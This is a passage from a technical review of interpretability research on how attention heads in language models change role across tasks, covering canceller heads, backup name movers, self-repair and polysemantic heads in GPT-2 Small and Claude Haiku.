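Training fixes only $W_O W_V$ in this sum. The vectors $x_j$ depend on the prompt and on earlier components. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ depend on the same vectors through the QK circuit, and $u$ depends on which answers the task compares. A change in any of these can flip the sum's sign. A head's total effect can also change because later components respond differently to the same output. A reversal therefore shows that a task-relative label doesn't carry over to the new task. It counts against an intrinsic label only if no short description of the head's attention and output covers both tasks.

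### Writers and cancellers

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, sorts heads by whether they help or hinder the model in giving the right answer. This is a different Wang from the first author of the IOI study. Earlier researchers had run models on prompts with examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and combined the outputs of certain heads into a "function vector". Inserting this vector when a prompt has no examples can make the model perform the task. Wang asked whether all heads that are sensitive to the examples support the right answer.

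Each prompt contains four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, then a fifth pair for the model to label. Under the rule "A if the digits add up to more than 7", the prompt "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3," should continue with A. The rules fall into two families, one based on comparisons, such as whether the first digit is greater than 3, and the other on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang used both families with Pythia models of 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, which gives six settings.

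Wang first looked for heads whose direct logit attribution changed when the labels in the examples were in a random order, and added the heads with the largest attributions overall. This left 20 to 30 candidates per setting. The next step used pairs of prompts that end in the same query but follow different rules. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. Wang measured

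$$d_h = \text{average of } \frac{R_{\text{direct}} - R_{\text{corrupted}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ comes from the original prompt, $R_{\text{corrupted}}$ from the prompt with the other rule, and $R_{\text{direct}}$ from an intervention on the head's direct route to the answer. Suppose that changing the rule moves $R$ from +1 to −1, and that the intervention on the head moves it from −1 to −1.2. Then $d_h$ is −0.2 divided by 2, or −0.1. Wang calls heads with a reliable $d_h$ of at least 0.05 "writers" and those at −0.05 or below "cancellers". The six settings have 54 writers and 27 cancellers in total, counting a head once for each task in which it qualifies.

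Wang then tested the groups on 500 new prompts per setting. Zeroing the writers' outputs lowered $R$ by 0.25 to 0.99. Zeroing the cancellers' outputs raised $R$ by 0.13 to 0.29 and accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

The accuracy gains are weaker evidence than the changes in $R$. The intact models were right only 54.6% to 60.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zero, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +7.4 points. Replacing the writers' outputs with their averages also raised accuracy in all three divisibility settings, by 4.0 to 8.8 points, so a gain in accuracy doesn't single out the cancellers. The two measures can disagree because a small shift in $R$ can change the answer when the labels are nearly tied, while a large shift may not change it when they are far apart. The direction of the change in $R$ is more dependable,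 since it was negative for writers and positive for cancellers in every setting, whether their outputs were replaced with zero or with averages.

The effects of opposing heads can also cancel out when the heads are ablated together. In Pythia-410M with comparison rules, removing the writers changed $R$ by −0.25, removing the cancellers changed it by +0.29, and removing both barely changed it. Someone who ablated all fourteen heads together would conclude that they don't matter. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect is also misleading, because it misses nearly all of one group. Across the three models, the top-20 lists for comparison rules contained 9 of the 14 cancellers and only 1 of the 27 writers. For divisibility rules, they contained 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers.

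### Cancellers that support antonyms

The groups found with one rule family kept their roles when Wang tested them on the other. Wang then tried the groups from Pythia-410M on two vocabulary tasks, each with four examples. On country capitals, removing either group of cancellers raised the right answer's logit, by 0.14 or 0.23. But on antonyms, removing the cancellers found with comparison rules lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, which cuts its odds against a rival word whose logit stays the same to about a fifth. Removing the cancellers found with divisibility rules had no clear effect on antonyms (+0.03).

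Comparing the groups' members narrows down the source of the reversal. All three heads in the divisibility group (11.4, 12.0 and 14.3) also belong to the comparison group. Removing only these three hardly affects antonyms, so the drop of 1.56 must depend on the comparison group's other three heads (10.8, 13.1 and 19.15), perhaps in combination with the shared ones. Those other three were fairly weak cancellers on the original task, with $d_h$ between −0.06 and −0.10.

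Head 11.4 (L11.H4 in Wang's notation) was the strongest canceller in Pythia-410M on both rule tasks. It also reverses on antonyms, where removing it lowers the right answer's logit, but only by 0.069. On capitals its effect is close to zero, even though both groups that contain it are still suppressive there. We can therefore infer little about this head from the group's reversal.

The vocabulary tasks also used a different score, the logit of the right answer alone instead of a comparison of two labels. Changing the score can by itself reverse a head's contribution, but it can't explain the contrast between antonyms and capitals, because Wang scored both the same way.

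These results show that the heads' contributions change, but Wang didn't test whether the heads follow different rules on different tasks. One clue is that almost all of head 11.4's negative contribution on the rule tasks comes from the labels in the examples. Wang kept the head's attention weights fixed and shuffled the value vectors among positions, so that each weight applied to the wrong content. This removed 82% of the negative contribution with comparison rules and 52% with divisibility rules. The head's effect therefore depends on the content at the positions it attends to and isn't a fixed bias against the right answer.

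Head 11.4 may lower the logit of any label it attends to. This would suppress the right answer on the rule tasks, where it is one of two recurring labels, but much less on antonyms, where it is usually a new word. The hypothesis would explain why the head stops suppressing the answer on antonyms, but not why removing the head lowers the right antonym's logit. Either the hypothesis is incomplete, or the head's small positive effect on that logit comes through later components.

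### The same facts with a different question

Wang's tasks differ in both their wording and what the model has to do, whereas Mohapatra and Bassett kept the facts in the prompt fixed and changed only the question. Each prompt states whether the links A→B, B→C and A→C between made-up names are present. The model must say either whether A→B and B→C are both present, forming a path, or whether the direct link A→C is present. If the path exists but the direct link doesn't, the right answer is "true" to the first question and "false" to the second.

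They studied three attention heads at increasing depths, and one later point in the residual stream, in five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each site's importance to the answer and its influence on later sites, as defined earlier. To measure influence, they pushed a site two standard deviations up, and separately two down, along a direction that separates the two questions. They then recorded the later site's position along its own such direction, also in standard deviations. If the later site is at 0.5 after the upward push and 0.3 after the downward one, the influence is the difference of 0.2 divided by the 4 standard deviations between the pushes, or 0.05.

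In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the second was −0.0145 for the path question and about +0.001 for the direct link. Its influence on the third head rose from 0.0107 to 0.0238. The facts and the size of the push were the same, so the later heads responded differently because the question had changed. The responses are small. At the largest of these values, a push of four standard deviations moves the later head by about 0.1 standard deviations.

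Mohapatra and Bassett found that changing the task altered influence more than importance, but this result depends on the residual-stream site. That site accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared size of the importance profile, so the three heads contribute little to it. When Mohapatra and Bassett compared the heads alone, influence changed more than importance in Qwen and Llama and less in Gemma and Falcon-H1-7B, and none of the four differences was statistically clear. It is still unclear which measure is more stable across tasks for individual heads.

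### Changing the task inside the model

In one experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett used two simpler questions, "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" and the same question about Fact 2. They computed the average difference between the model's internal states under the two questions, using only graphs where both questions have the same answer. They then added this difference to the residual stream before layer 12, from the part of the question that specifies the fact to the end of the prompt, without changing the written question.

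In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the edit switched the model's answer to that of the question the prompt didn't ask on all 512 prompts per model where the two questions have opposite answers. On the 512 prompts where the answers agree, the model still answered correctly. Random edits of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers.

The researchers then checked which facts the second and third heads responded to. For each fact, they compared a head's output when the fact was present with its output when the fact was absent, and averaged the squared distance between the two. With the written question always about Fact 1, the responses were as follows:

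| Model and head | Response to Fact 1, before and after the edit | Response to Fact 2, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 26.9 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 32.7 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, 24.17 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, 32.13 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

Fact 2's share of the response to all three facts rose by 78.9 and 97.1 percentage points in the two Gemma heads, and by 68.7 and 91.8 points in the two Qwen heads.

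The two responses almost exactly trade places, so the labels "responds to Fact 1" and "responds to Fact 2" would each be wrong half the time. The swap fits a single rule such as "carries the value of the requested fact", but it also fits "carries the answer". Mohapatra and Bassett had shortlisted these heads because their outputs separated prompts with the answer "true" from prompts with the answer "false", and a head that tracks the answer has to respond to whichever fact determines it. The shift also wasn't limited to these heads. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is a complete shift to the other fact, the median late-layer head scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

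Single heads contributed little to the switch in the answer. In Gemma, the edit moved the logit margin for the originally right answer from +8.99 to −8.97. Restoring one head to its unedited output while leaving the edit in place recovered 0.20 logits for the earlier head and 0.29 for the later one, or 1.1% and 1.6% of the shift. In Qwen, it recovered 0.6% and 1.4%. What a head responds to can therefore change almost completely while the head has very little effect on the answer, at least when the rest of the model can compensate.

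### Different responses from a fixed function

Mohapatra and Bassett also asked whether the relationship between two heads changes with the task. For each prompt, they pushed the second head in two directions and recorded the changes in the third head's output as a matrix, once before the internal edit and once after it. They then changed a fact at the second head and used the matrices to predict the third head's response. In Gemma, predictions from the matrix for the current state had 53.6% less squared error than predictions from the average of the two matrices. In Qwen they had 5.0% less, and both sets of predictions were poor. Compared with predicting no response, using the current state's matrix removed 82% of the error in Gemma but only 19% in Qwen.

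Each matrix describes the model's response only near one internal state, so the same rule can produce two different matrices. For example, the function $y = x^2$ has a slope of 2 at $x = 1$ and −2 at $x = -1$, so a small increase in $x$ raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second. Attention is also non-linear, and the matrices cover everything that happens between the two heads, including the effects of other components.

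In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph questions and asked them whether two links were both present. To hold the second head's contribution fixed, they added the same vector to its output in two contexts. The vector represented one link changing from absent to present, which affects the answer only if the other link is present. The third head's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the change could affect the answer. In Gemma, however, this held for only one of the two links. For the other, the effect was slightly negative after controls.

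This is good evidence that a head's effect depends on the state of the components that receive its output. It counts against labels like "S-inhibition" that describe an effect on other heads, unless the label also specifies when the effect occurs. It isn't evidence against labels for what the head itself computes, because the researchers chose the head's output.

### Backup heads and self-repair

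A head's contribution can also change when the prompt and the question stay the same but another component is removed. The best-known case is the backup name movers of the IOI circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensate. Before the removal, four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one favored the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

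The IOI team suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains it to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Self-repair also occurs outside such narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on text from the Pile, a large public collection, and examined the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, subsequent components compensated for part of the lost effect, but never reliably all of it. This happens partly because removing a head's output can shrink the residual stream, and the normalisation step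 then scales up everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that counteract an earlier head's output and stop doing so when that head is removed.

Copy suppression is another cause of self-repair. A head that lowers the logit of a predicted name suppresses it less once the name movers no longer predict it. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on IOI to the two negative heads. They also examined the weights connecting the name movers to the backup heads, and found that backup heads attend less to a name that a name mover is already copying.

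This suggests a single rule for the backup heads, something like "copy names that nothing has predicted yet". They add little to the logit for "Mary" when the name movers are present, but attend to her more and add more when the name movers are gone, so they appear to take over although their rule is the same. The rule is only approximate, because McDougall and colleagues found that the part of the residual stream that directly predicts the name doesn't have a large effect on self-repair. The backup heads must also respond to something else.

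Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the takeover in more detail. On their prompts, removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from +0.57 to +1.68. The more name movers they removed, the more the backup heads contributed. When they removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backup heads' output does support the answer.

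Gong and colleagues also tested how well backup heads can be identified in advance. They scored every head by how much its ablation effect grew once the name movers were removed. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, it did so only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The best score that used only the intact model reached 66.5%. A head's backup role is therefore relative to a particular set of missing heads.

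The evidence outside the IOI circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their score with directly measured repair in twelve tests across four groups of heads, including induction heads and S-inhibition heads. The correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12.

### A switch or a sliding scale

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup heads respond in proportion to the name movers' signal, even in the intact model. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this graded response from one that switches on only when the name movers are removed, because it compares only two states, with and without the component.

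They therefore varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 by degrees. A setting of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the signal as it is, $\lambda = -1$ replaces it with the signal from the same sentence with the names exchanged, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between. At each setting they measured how much a later head $r$ contributed to the right answer, and they fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

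Suppose a head contributes $\text{own}_r + \lambda\gamma_r$, with $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$. In the intact model, where $\lambda = 1$, it contributes −0.3, so a researcher would call it a negative head. An average ablation puts the signal at roughly $\lambda = 0$, where the head contributes +0.2 and looks like a backup head. At $\lambda = -1$ it contributes +0.7.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the ten heads of the IOI circuit in later layers than these name movers. The fitted lines for seven of them had slopes clearly different from zero, all negative. Head 10.7, the copy suppression head, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded, although both are labelled "backup name mover".

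The tenth head, 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it receives much of the name movers' signal through head 10.7. When the researchers controlled 10.7 together with the name movers, 11.10's response became nearly straight and almost four times as steep. Even the slope therefore depends on which other heads are free to respond.

The weights offer some independent support. Across the ten heads, the slope was steeper where the name movers' output lined up better with the later head's query weights (rank correlation 0.82). The key and value weights showed no such relationship. This fits McDougall's finding that the name movers change where the later heads attend.

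Ahmad and colleagues also found reversals in four larger models that judged statements true or false. They weakened the one or two neurons that account for most of the verdict, then inverted their signal and amplified the inverted signal. The contribution of one later neuron in Gemma-2-9B changed from −2.1 to +3.9, and that of one in Qwen2.5-7B from −5.7 to +8.7. A researcher who measured either neuron only before these changes would have concluded that it works against the right answer.

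The straight line is an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at three settings and checked it at two settings in between, where many smooth curves would have fit equally well. Beyond $\lambda = -1$, the responses level off. Still, the evidence for the IOI circuit favors a gradual response over an all-or-nothing one. A gradual response agrees with what Gong and colleagues saw as they removed more name movers, and the backup heads already contribute +0.57 in the intact model.

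Components can also oppose each other when none has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the layer before it had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of the earlier layer's output, the correction changed roughly in proportion. A layer's contribution on ordinary text therefore depends partly on what the previous layer has written. This pattern can't explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit, because GPT-2 doesn't show it. The study also doesn't examine individual heads.

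### What would show that no single rule fits

Wang's antonym result and the ablation studies show that the heads' effect on the answer changed. Mohapatra and Bassett's table shows that the heads' response to particular facts changed. In all these cases the heads' inputs had also changed, so each head may still follow a fixed rule. To rule out a particular rule, one needs two inputs on which the head would behave the same under that rule but actually behaves differently.

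Suppose the proposed rule for head 11.4 of Pythia-410M is "lowers the logit of any word it attends to". A researcher could test it over the whole vocabulary with the OV calculation that McDougall's team used for head 10.7. If the head lowered the logits of "A" and "B" but raised those of most adjectives, the rule would be false, regardless of what the head contributed to either task. If it lowered nearly all words' logits, the part of the rule about the head's output would hold, and the reversal on antonyms would have to come from where the head attends or from later components.

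A researcher can always repair a failed rule by adding an exception, so one failure doesn't show that every rule fails. For example, "lowers single letters and raises adjectives" would cover the hypothetical result above. To test whether the repaired rule describes the head or just lists cases, the researcher could write it using some tasks and then use it to predict the head's attention and output on others. If one short rule predicted the head's behavior on the new tasks about as well as rules written separately for each, an intrinsic label would be justified. If each new task needed another exception and the earlier exceptions didn't help, the head would be polysemantic for practical purposes, and its labels would have to specify the task.

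## What named heads do on ordinary text and altered prompts

To test a rule for what a head does, researchers can use inputs that didn't inform the rule. They can run the model on a large sample of ordinary text and see where the head is most active. They can also keep the original task but alter the prompts so that the label predicts behavior the head may not show.

Such a test can show that the label describes a special case of something broader, or that it names only one of several unrelated functions. It can also reveal only a partial pattern that no short description fits. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that the usual way of naming heads hides these differences. It produces a list of separate names that doesn't show how the heads are related and works poorly for heads with several functions.

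### Heads with several jobs

The HeadVis study of Claude Haiku 3.5 re-examined some heads that earlier work had named based on single tasks. One is an early-layer "line width head", which helps the model track line length in text with regular line breaks. It attends from a newline to the previous newline and computes the width of the line with help from character-counting heads in the layer before.

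Luger and colleagues examined the head's attention on a broad sample of text and found two further behaviours. The model's tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so "1776" becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These two behaviours and the newline behaviour covered most of the examples they saw.

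Three behaviours that look different to a reader might still be the same inside the head, if its weights turn the different tokens into similar vectors. To check this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it writes most strongly. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs.

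They are "fairly confident" that the head is polysemantic. They use the clusters as a source of hypotheses, because vectors can differ along directions that don't affect attention. They haven't run a more direct test, which would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and check whether the three together reproduce the original. A head has more room for unrelated jobs than a neuron, because it can write the output of each job in a different direction.

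Even the separate jobs are hard to describe exactly. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the breakdown into features had suggested a limit. The label "links the two halves of a year" would have fitted every example they had looked at, but it would have been wrong for 1990.

Researchers found a similar mixture in head 1.4 of a small model with four attention layers and no MLP layers. In a circuit that writes documentation for Python functions, this head acted as an induction head at one position and as a loose previous token head at another. To see what else it did, they examined about five million rows of attention from 5,000 training texts, each row showing where the head attends from one token. They assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the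 attention.

The most common behaviour was attending to a few preceding tokens, followed by attending to markers at the start or end of a text, which the researchers counted as inactivity. Many rows fitted none of their categories, including about 87% of those for a newline followed by three or seven spaces. The researchers think most of these show attention to an earlier newline with deeper indentation.

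They then tested whether each behaviour matters to the model's predictions by writing prompts with an obvious next token and forcing the head to attend only to the start of the text.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first, before and after | Average probability of right token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
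| Attending to preceding tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The large drops appeared only when the researchers blocked the head at the position where it was performing the behaviour. This is stronger evidence than clusters of vectors, because it shows that the model uses each behaviour. It doesn't show how one set of weights produces all three, and the researchers say they made little progress on that question. A researcher who studied only one of the three sets of prompts would have good causal evidence for a label that left out most of what the head does.

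### A survey of every head in GPT-2 Small

A few striking heads can't show how common multiple jobs are. In 2024, researchers examined all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large set. Here the vector $z$ was the outputs of all twelve heads in a layer, placed end to end:

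$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active on the current text, and $b$ is a constant. Because $z$ consists of twelve blocks, one per head, so does each $d_i$. The length of a head's block indicates how much the head contributes to that feature. For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the longest blocks, looked at the texts that activate them, and checked whether the ten features shared a theme.

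All ten features seemed related in only 14 heads (9.7%). In another eight heads, all but one or two features seemed related, and four heads had features in exactly two categories. The researchers concluded that more than 90% of the heads do at least two jobs, and they named the 14 as possible exceptions.

The researchers used ablation to check one polysemantic head, 10.2, whose top features included copying whole numbers and completing web addresses. They wrote artificial prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 increased the prediction error on both sets of prompts clearly more than removing its neighbours did.

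The 90% estimate depends on how broad a theme the annotator accepts. The ten features of head 5.10 all respond to the general subject of a text and promote words that suit it. The researchers counted this head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, but they acknowledge that "context head" would also be a reasonable description. A more lenient annotator would have found more single-purpose heads. The method can also undercount polysemantic heads, because a head may have other jobs that rank below the top ten features. The researchers regard a mixed list as evidence against a single job, but a uniform list as only weak evidence for one.

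The survey is still useful as a check on older labels, because the annotator mostly didn't know which heads earlier studies had named. Several of the heads belong to the IOI circuit:

| Head | Label in the IOI circuit | Main theme in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate token head | Duplicate tokens (8 of 10 features) |
| 4.11 | Previous token head | Previous token (all 10) |
| 6.9 | Induction head | Induction (all 10) |
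| 7.9 | S-inhibition head | Phrases of reasoning and justification (8 of 10) |
| 9.9 | Name mover head | Copying, usually of names, with some induction |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover head | Physical position or state, such as "up" and "full" |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover head | Official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover head | Completions with capital letters |

Labels that describe an attention pattern match the survey well, and "name mover" matches it fairly well. Labels that describe a place in the circuit, such as "S-inhibition" and "backup", have no counterpart in the survey. The researchers suggest that the IOI roles of some heads may not be their main function. The survey's entry for head 10.10 also agrees with that head's role in the acronym circuit, where it moves letters.

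The survey also found a difference between two heads that a standard test would class together. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both do induction, but the strongest examples for 5.1 repeated several tokens in a row. The researchers took such passages from the training text and altered them so that only one token matched. Head 5.1's average induction score fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's stayed around 0.45. The label "induction head" fits both heads but is too broad to predict this difference.

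### Answer selection and relevant content

The second Haiku head got its label from a multiple-choice question. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Earlier analysis had shown that the model answers "B" because information flows from the "B" in the list to the end of the prompt, but it couldn't explain why the model attended to that option.

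Kamath and colleagues explained it by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If the query position has features $q_a$ and the key position has features $k_b$, each scaled by how active it is, the score includes the sum

$$\sum_{a,b} q_a^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, k_b,$$

and the largest terms show which pairs of properties attract the head's attention. (The full expression also has terms for constants and for whatever the features miss.) In the heads that carried the answer, a "correct answer" feature on the key side contributed strongly. It did so partly through a constant term in the query, so these heads lean towards correct answers even when nothing in the prompt asks for a choice. The lean is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers confirmed the account by weakening the feature on option B and adding it to another option, which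 changed the model's answer.

They explained in a note that they named heads by their role in the prompt being studied and didn't generally expect that to be the only role. In another of their examples, a passage about "Aunt Sally", they called a head a "previous token" head because it attends from "Sally" to "Aunt". But its attention came mainly from a match between a "first name" feature and a feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". A head that works this way might not attend to the previous token in a sentence without names.

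When Luger and colleagues ran the answer selection head on ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. They hadn't expected many, since such questions are rare and a head is unlikely to specialize in them. The attention patterns were hard to interpret, and the vectors formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

The breakdown into features was more informative. Besides the multiple-choice case, Luger and colleagues examined a dialogue between two speakers and a function that classifies the sentiment of text. In each, the head copied whatever was stored at the token it attended to. The key-side features were for content that the model had marked as relevant, and the query-side features were for being about to produce such content. They therefore suggest that the head helps the model repeat earlier material by identifying what is about to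 be mentioned. If so, the label "answer selection" is correct but too narrow.

They also considered that the head might do many separate things that only look alike when described loosely, since the feature pairs in the three examples had no members in common. To test this, they passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, which had been nearly at right angles to it in the residual stream. The head's weights therefore treat these different properties as similar. For the year behaviour of the line width head, the same calculation returned only features about years.

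This is decent evidence for a single job, because it comes from the weights and doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of similarity. But it covers only a few features. Luger and colleagues call the single-job reading their "best guess" and say they aren't fully convinced. They also point out that without a precise description of "relevant", nobody can count the exceptions in a large sample. The broader label is probably more accurate than "answer selection", but for now it is harder to prove wrong.

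The account of the original task isn't settled either. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* reports tests of Llama 3 models on prompts that put the question before the options and prompts that put it after them. When the options come first, a transformer processes them before the question, so it can't yet have marked one of them as correct. Any model that answers such prompts needs another mechanism. The essay compares only the heads with the largest direct effects, and it acknowledges that a "correct answer" mechanism might use the same heads or work indirectly. Because it tests a different family of models, it is stronger evidence against generalising the explanation than against the finding about Haiku.

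### The head that attends to the foreign city

Luger and colleagues found the third head by listing the tokens it attends from and to most. Both lists were mostly places, with some people and teams. The examples didn't fit the obvious guess that the head links related names. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for playing for.

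They then wrote sentences in which one item didn't belong. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the one non-European country in a list. For a larger test, they generated 185 sentences that each named five cities and said all were in a certain country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. If its attention didn't depend on geography, this would happen about 20% of the time.

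The head's weights explain this result. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat alike, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. After the head's query and key weights transform them, the average is −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and +0.01 for a country and cities elsewhere. The head therefore lowers attention to a country's own cities rather than raising it for foreign ones, and the foreign city gets the attention that is left. Luger and colleagues call this behaviour same-set suppression for that reason.

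For the label to be intrinsic, this rule would have to explain the head's behaviour on ordinary text, and it does so poorly. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places. In others, the head attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what the head does with places, but they can't separate it cleanly from the rest, whereas they could separate the three jobs of the line width head.

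One puzzling example fit the same-set description once an earlier head's output was taken into account. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same-set head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features related to Zambia at the position of "a". The same-set head was responding to those features, which can't be seen from the tokens alone.

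Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. For the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. The direction of these differences fits the rule, but the rule doesn't explain why attention was about three times as high with Ivory Coast as with a typical foreign country. The label "same-set suppression" also describes only where the head attends, so a reader can't use it to predict what the head writes.

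### IOI sentences that repeat both names

Altered prompts can test a label more sharply than ordinary text, because researchers can choose a case where the label clearly implies a particular result. According to the original account of the IOI circuit, GPT-2 Small finds the right name by eliminating the repeated one. *Interpretability in the Wild* tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the usual prompt, so that both names are repeated. As a control, it added the same sentences about John instead, so that his name appears three times.

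| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The extra sentence alone did not hurt the model's performance in the control, so the harm comes from repeating Mary, as the account predicts. But if elimination were the whole mechanism, the model would have no basis for choosing between two repeated names, and it still preferred the right one about three times out of four.

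On these prompts, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Only the subject was repeated in the original prompts, so "inhibits the subject" and "inhibits a repeated name" predicted the same behaviour. The altered prompts support the second description, at least for sentences of this kind. The IOI team said they didn't fully understand what the heads do here, since neither their test prompts nor their reference prompts contained this pattern.

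In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) compared the full model with the published circuit run on its own. They used 200 prompts of each type, including some that mention Mary three times.

| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
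| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit outperformed the full model on prompts where the circuit's own algorithm should fail. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit alone, by replacing every connection outside it with an average. The published circuit lets only the second "John" reach the heads that detect repetition, because John was the only repeated name in the original prompts. The isolated circuit therefore doesn't detect that Mary is repeated too. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking", after the second mention of the subject.

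Inside the isolated circuit, most heads attended almost exactly as they had on the original prompts, with differences typically under 0.05. In the full model, several heads, including the name movers, changed more. Checking the labels only inside the circuit would therefore overestimate how well they carry over to the altered prompts.

Heads that share a label also behaved differently in the full model. S-inhibition head 8.6 split its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attended mostly to "John", and 8.10 also attended more to "John" than to "Mary". The preference of these three heads for "John" helps explain why the model usually gets the answer right. But "John" is both the current subject and the latest repeated name in the example prompts, so these prompts can't show which property the heads respond to.

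Nainani and colleagues searched again with path patching and found that the model uses the same 26 heads for the altered prompts. The only additions were connections from the repeated mentions of Mary, ten for the second mention and ten more for the third. They also found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads as before, but they call the S-inhibition heads "inhibition heads" because these heads may act against either name.

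The label "previous token head" fit head 2.2 less well than expected. On random tokens, the two heads with this label, 2.2 and 4.11, had scored highest in the model for attention to the previous token. With names, head 4.11 treated both names alike, but head 2.2 attended much more to whichever name came first in the sentence, a difference the random-token test did not show. The model also did better when Mary came first. Nainani and colleagues propose that head 2.2 helps decide which name to suppress, and leave a detailed study for later.

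### Different signals into the same name mover

Prompt changes that leave the task intact can be just as informative. The original study found that the circuit depends mainly on a position signal but couldn't determine what it encoded. Later researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the attention output of layer 5, which contains an induction head that helps produce this signal. The important features seemed to encode whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

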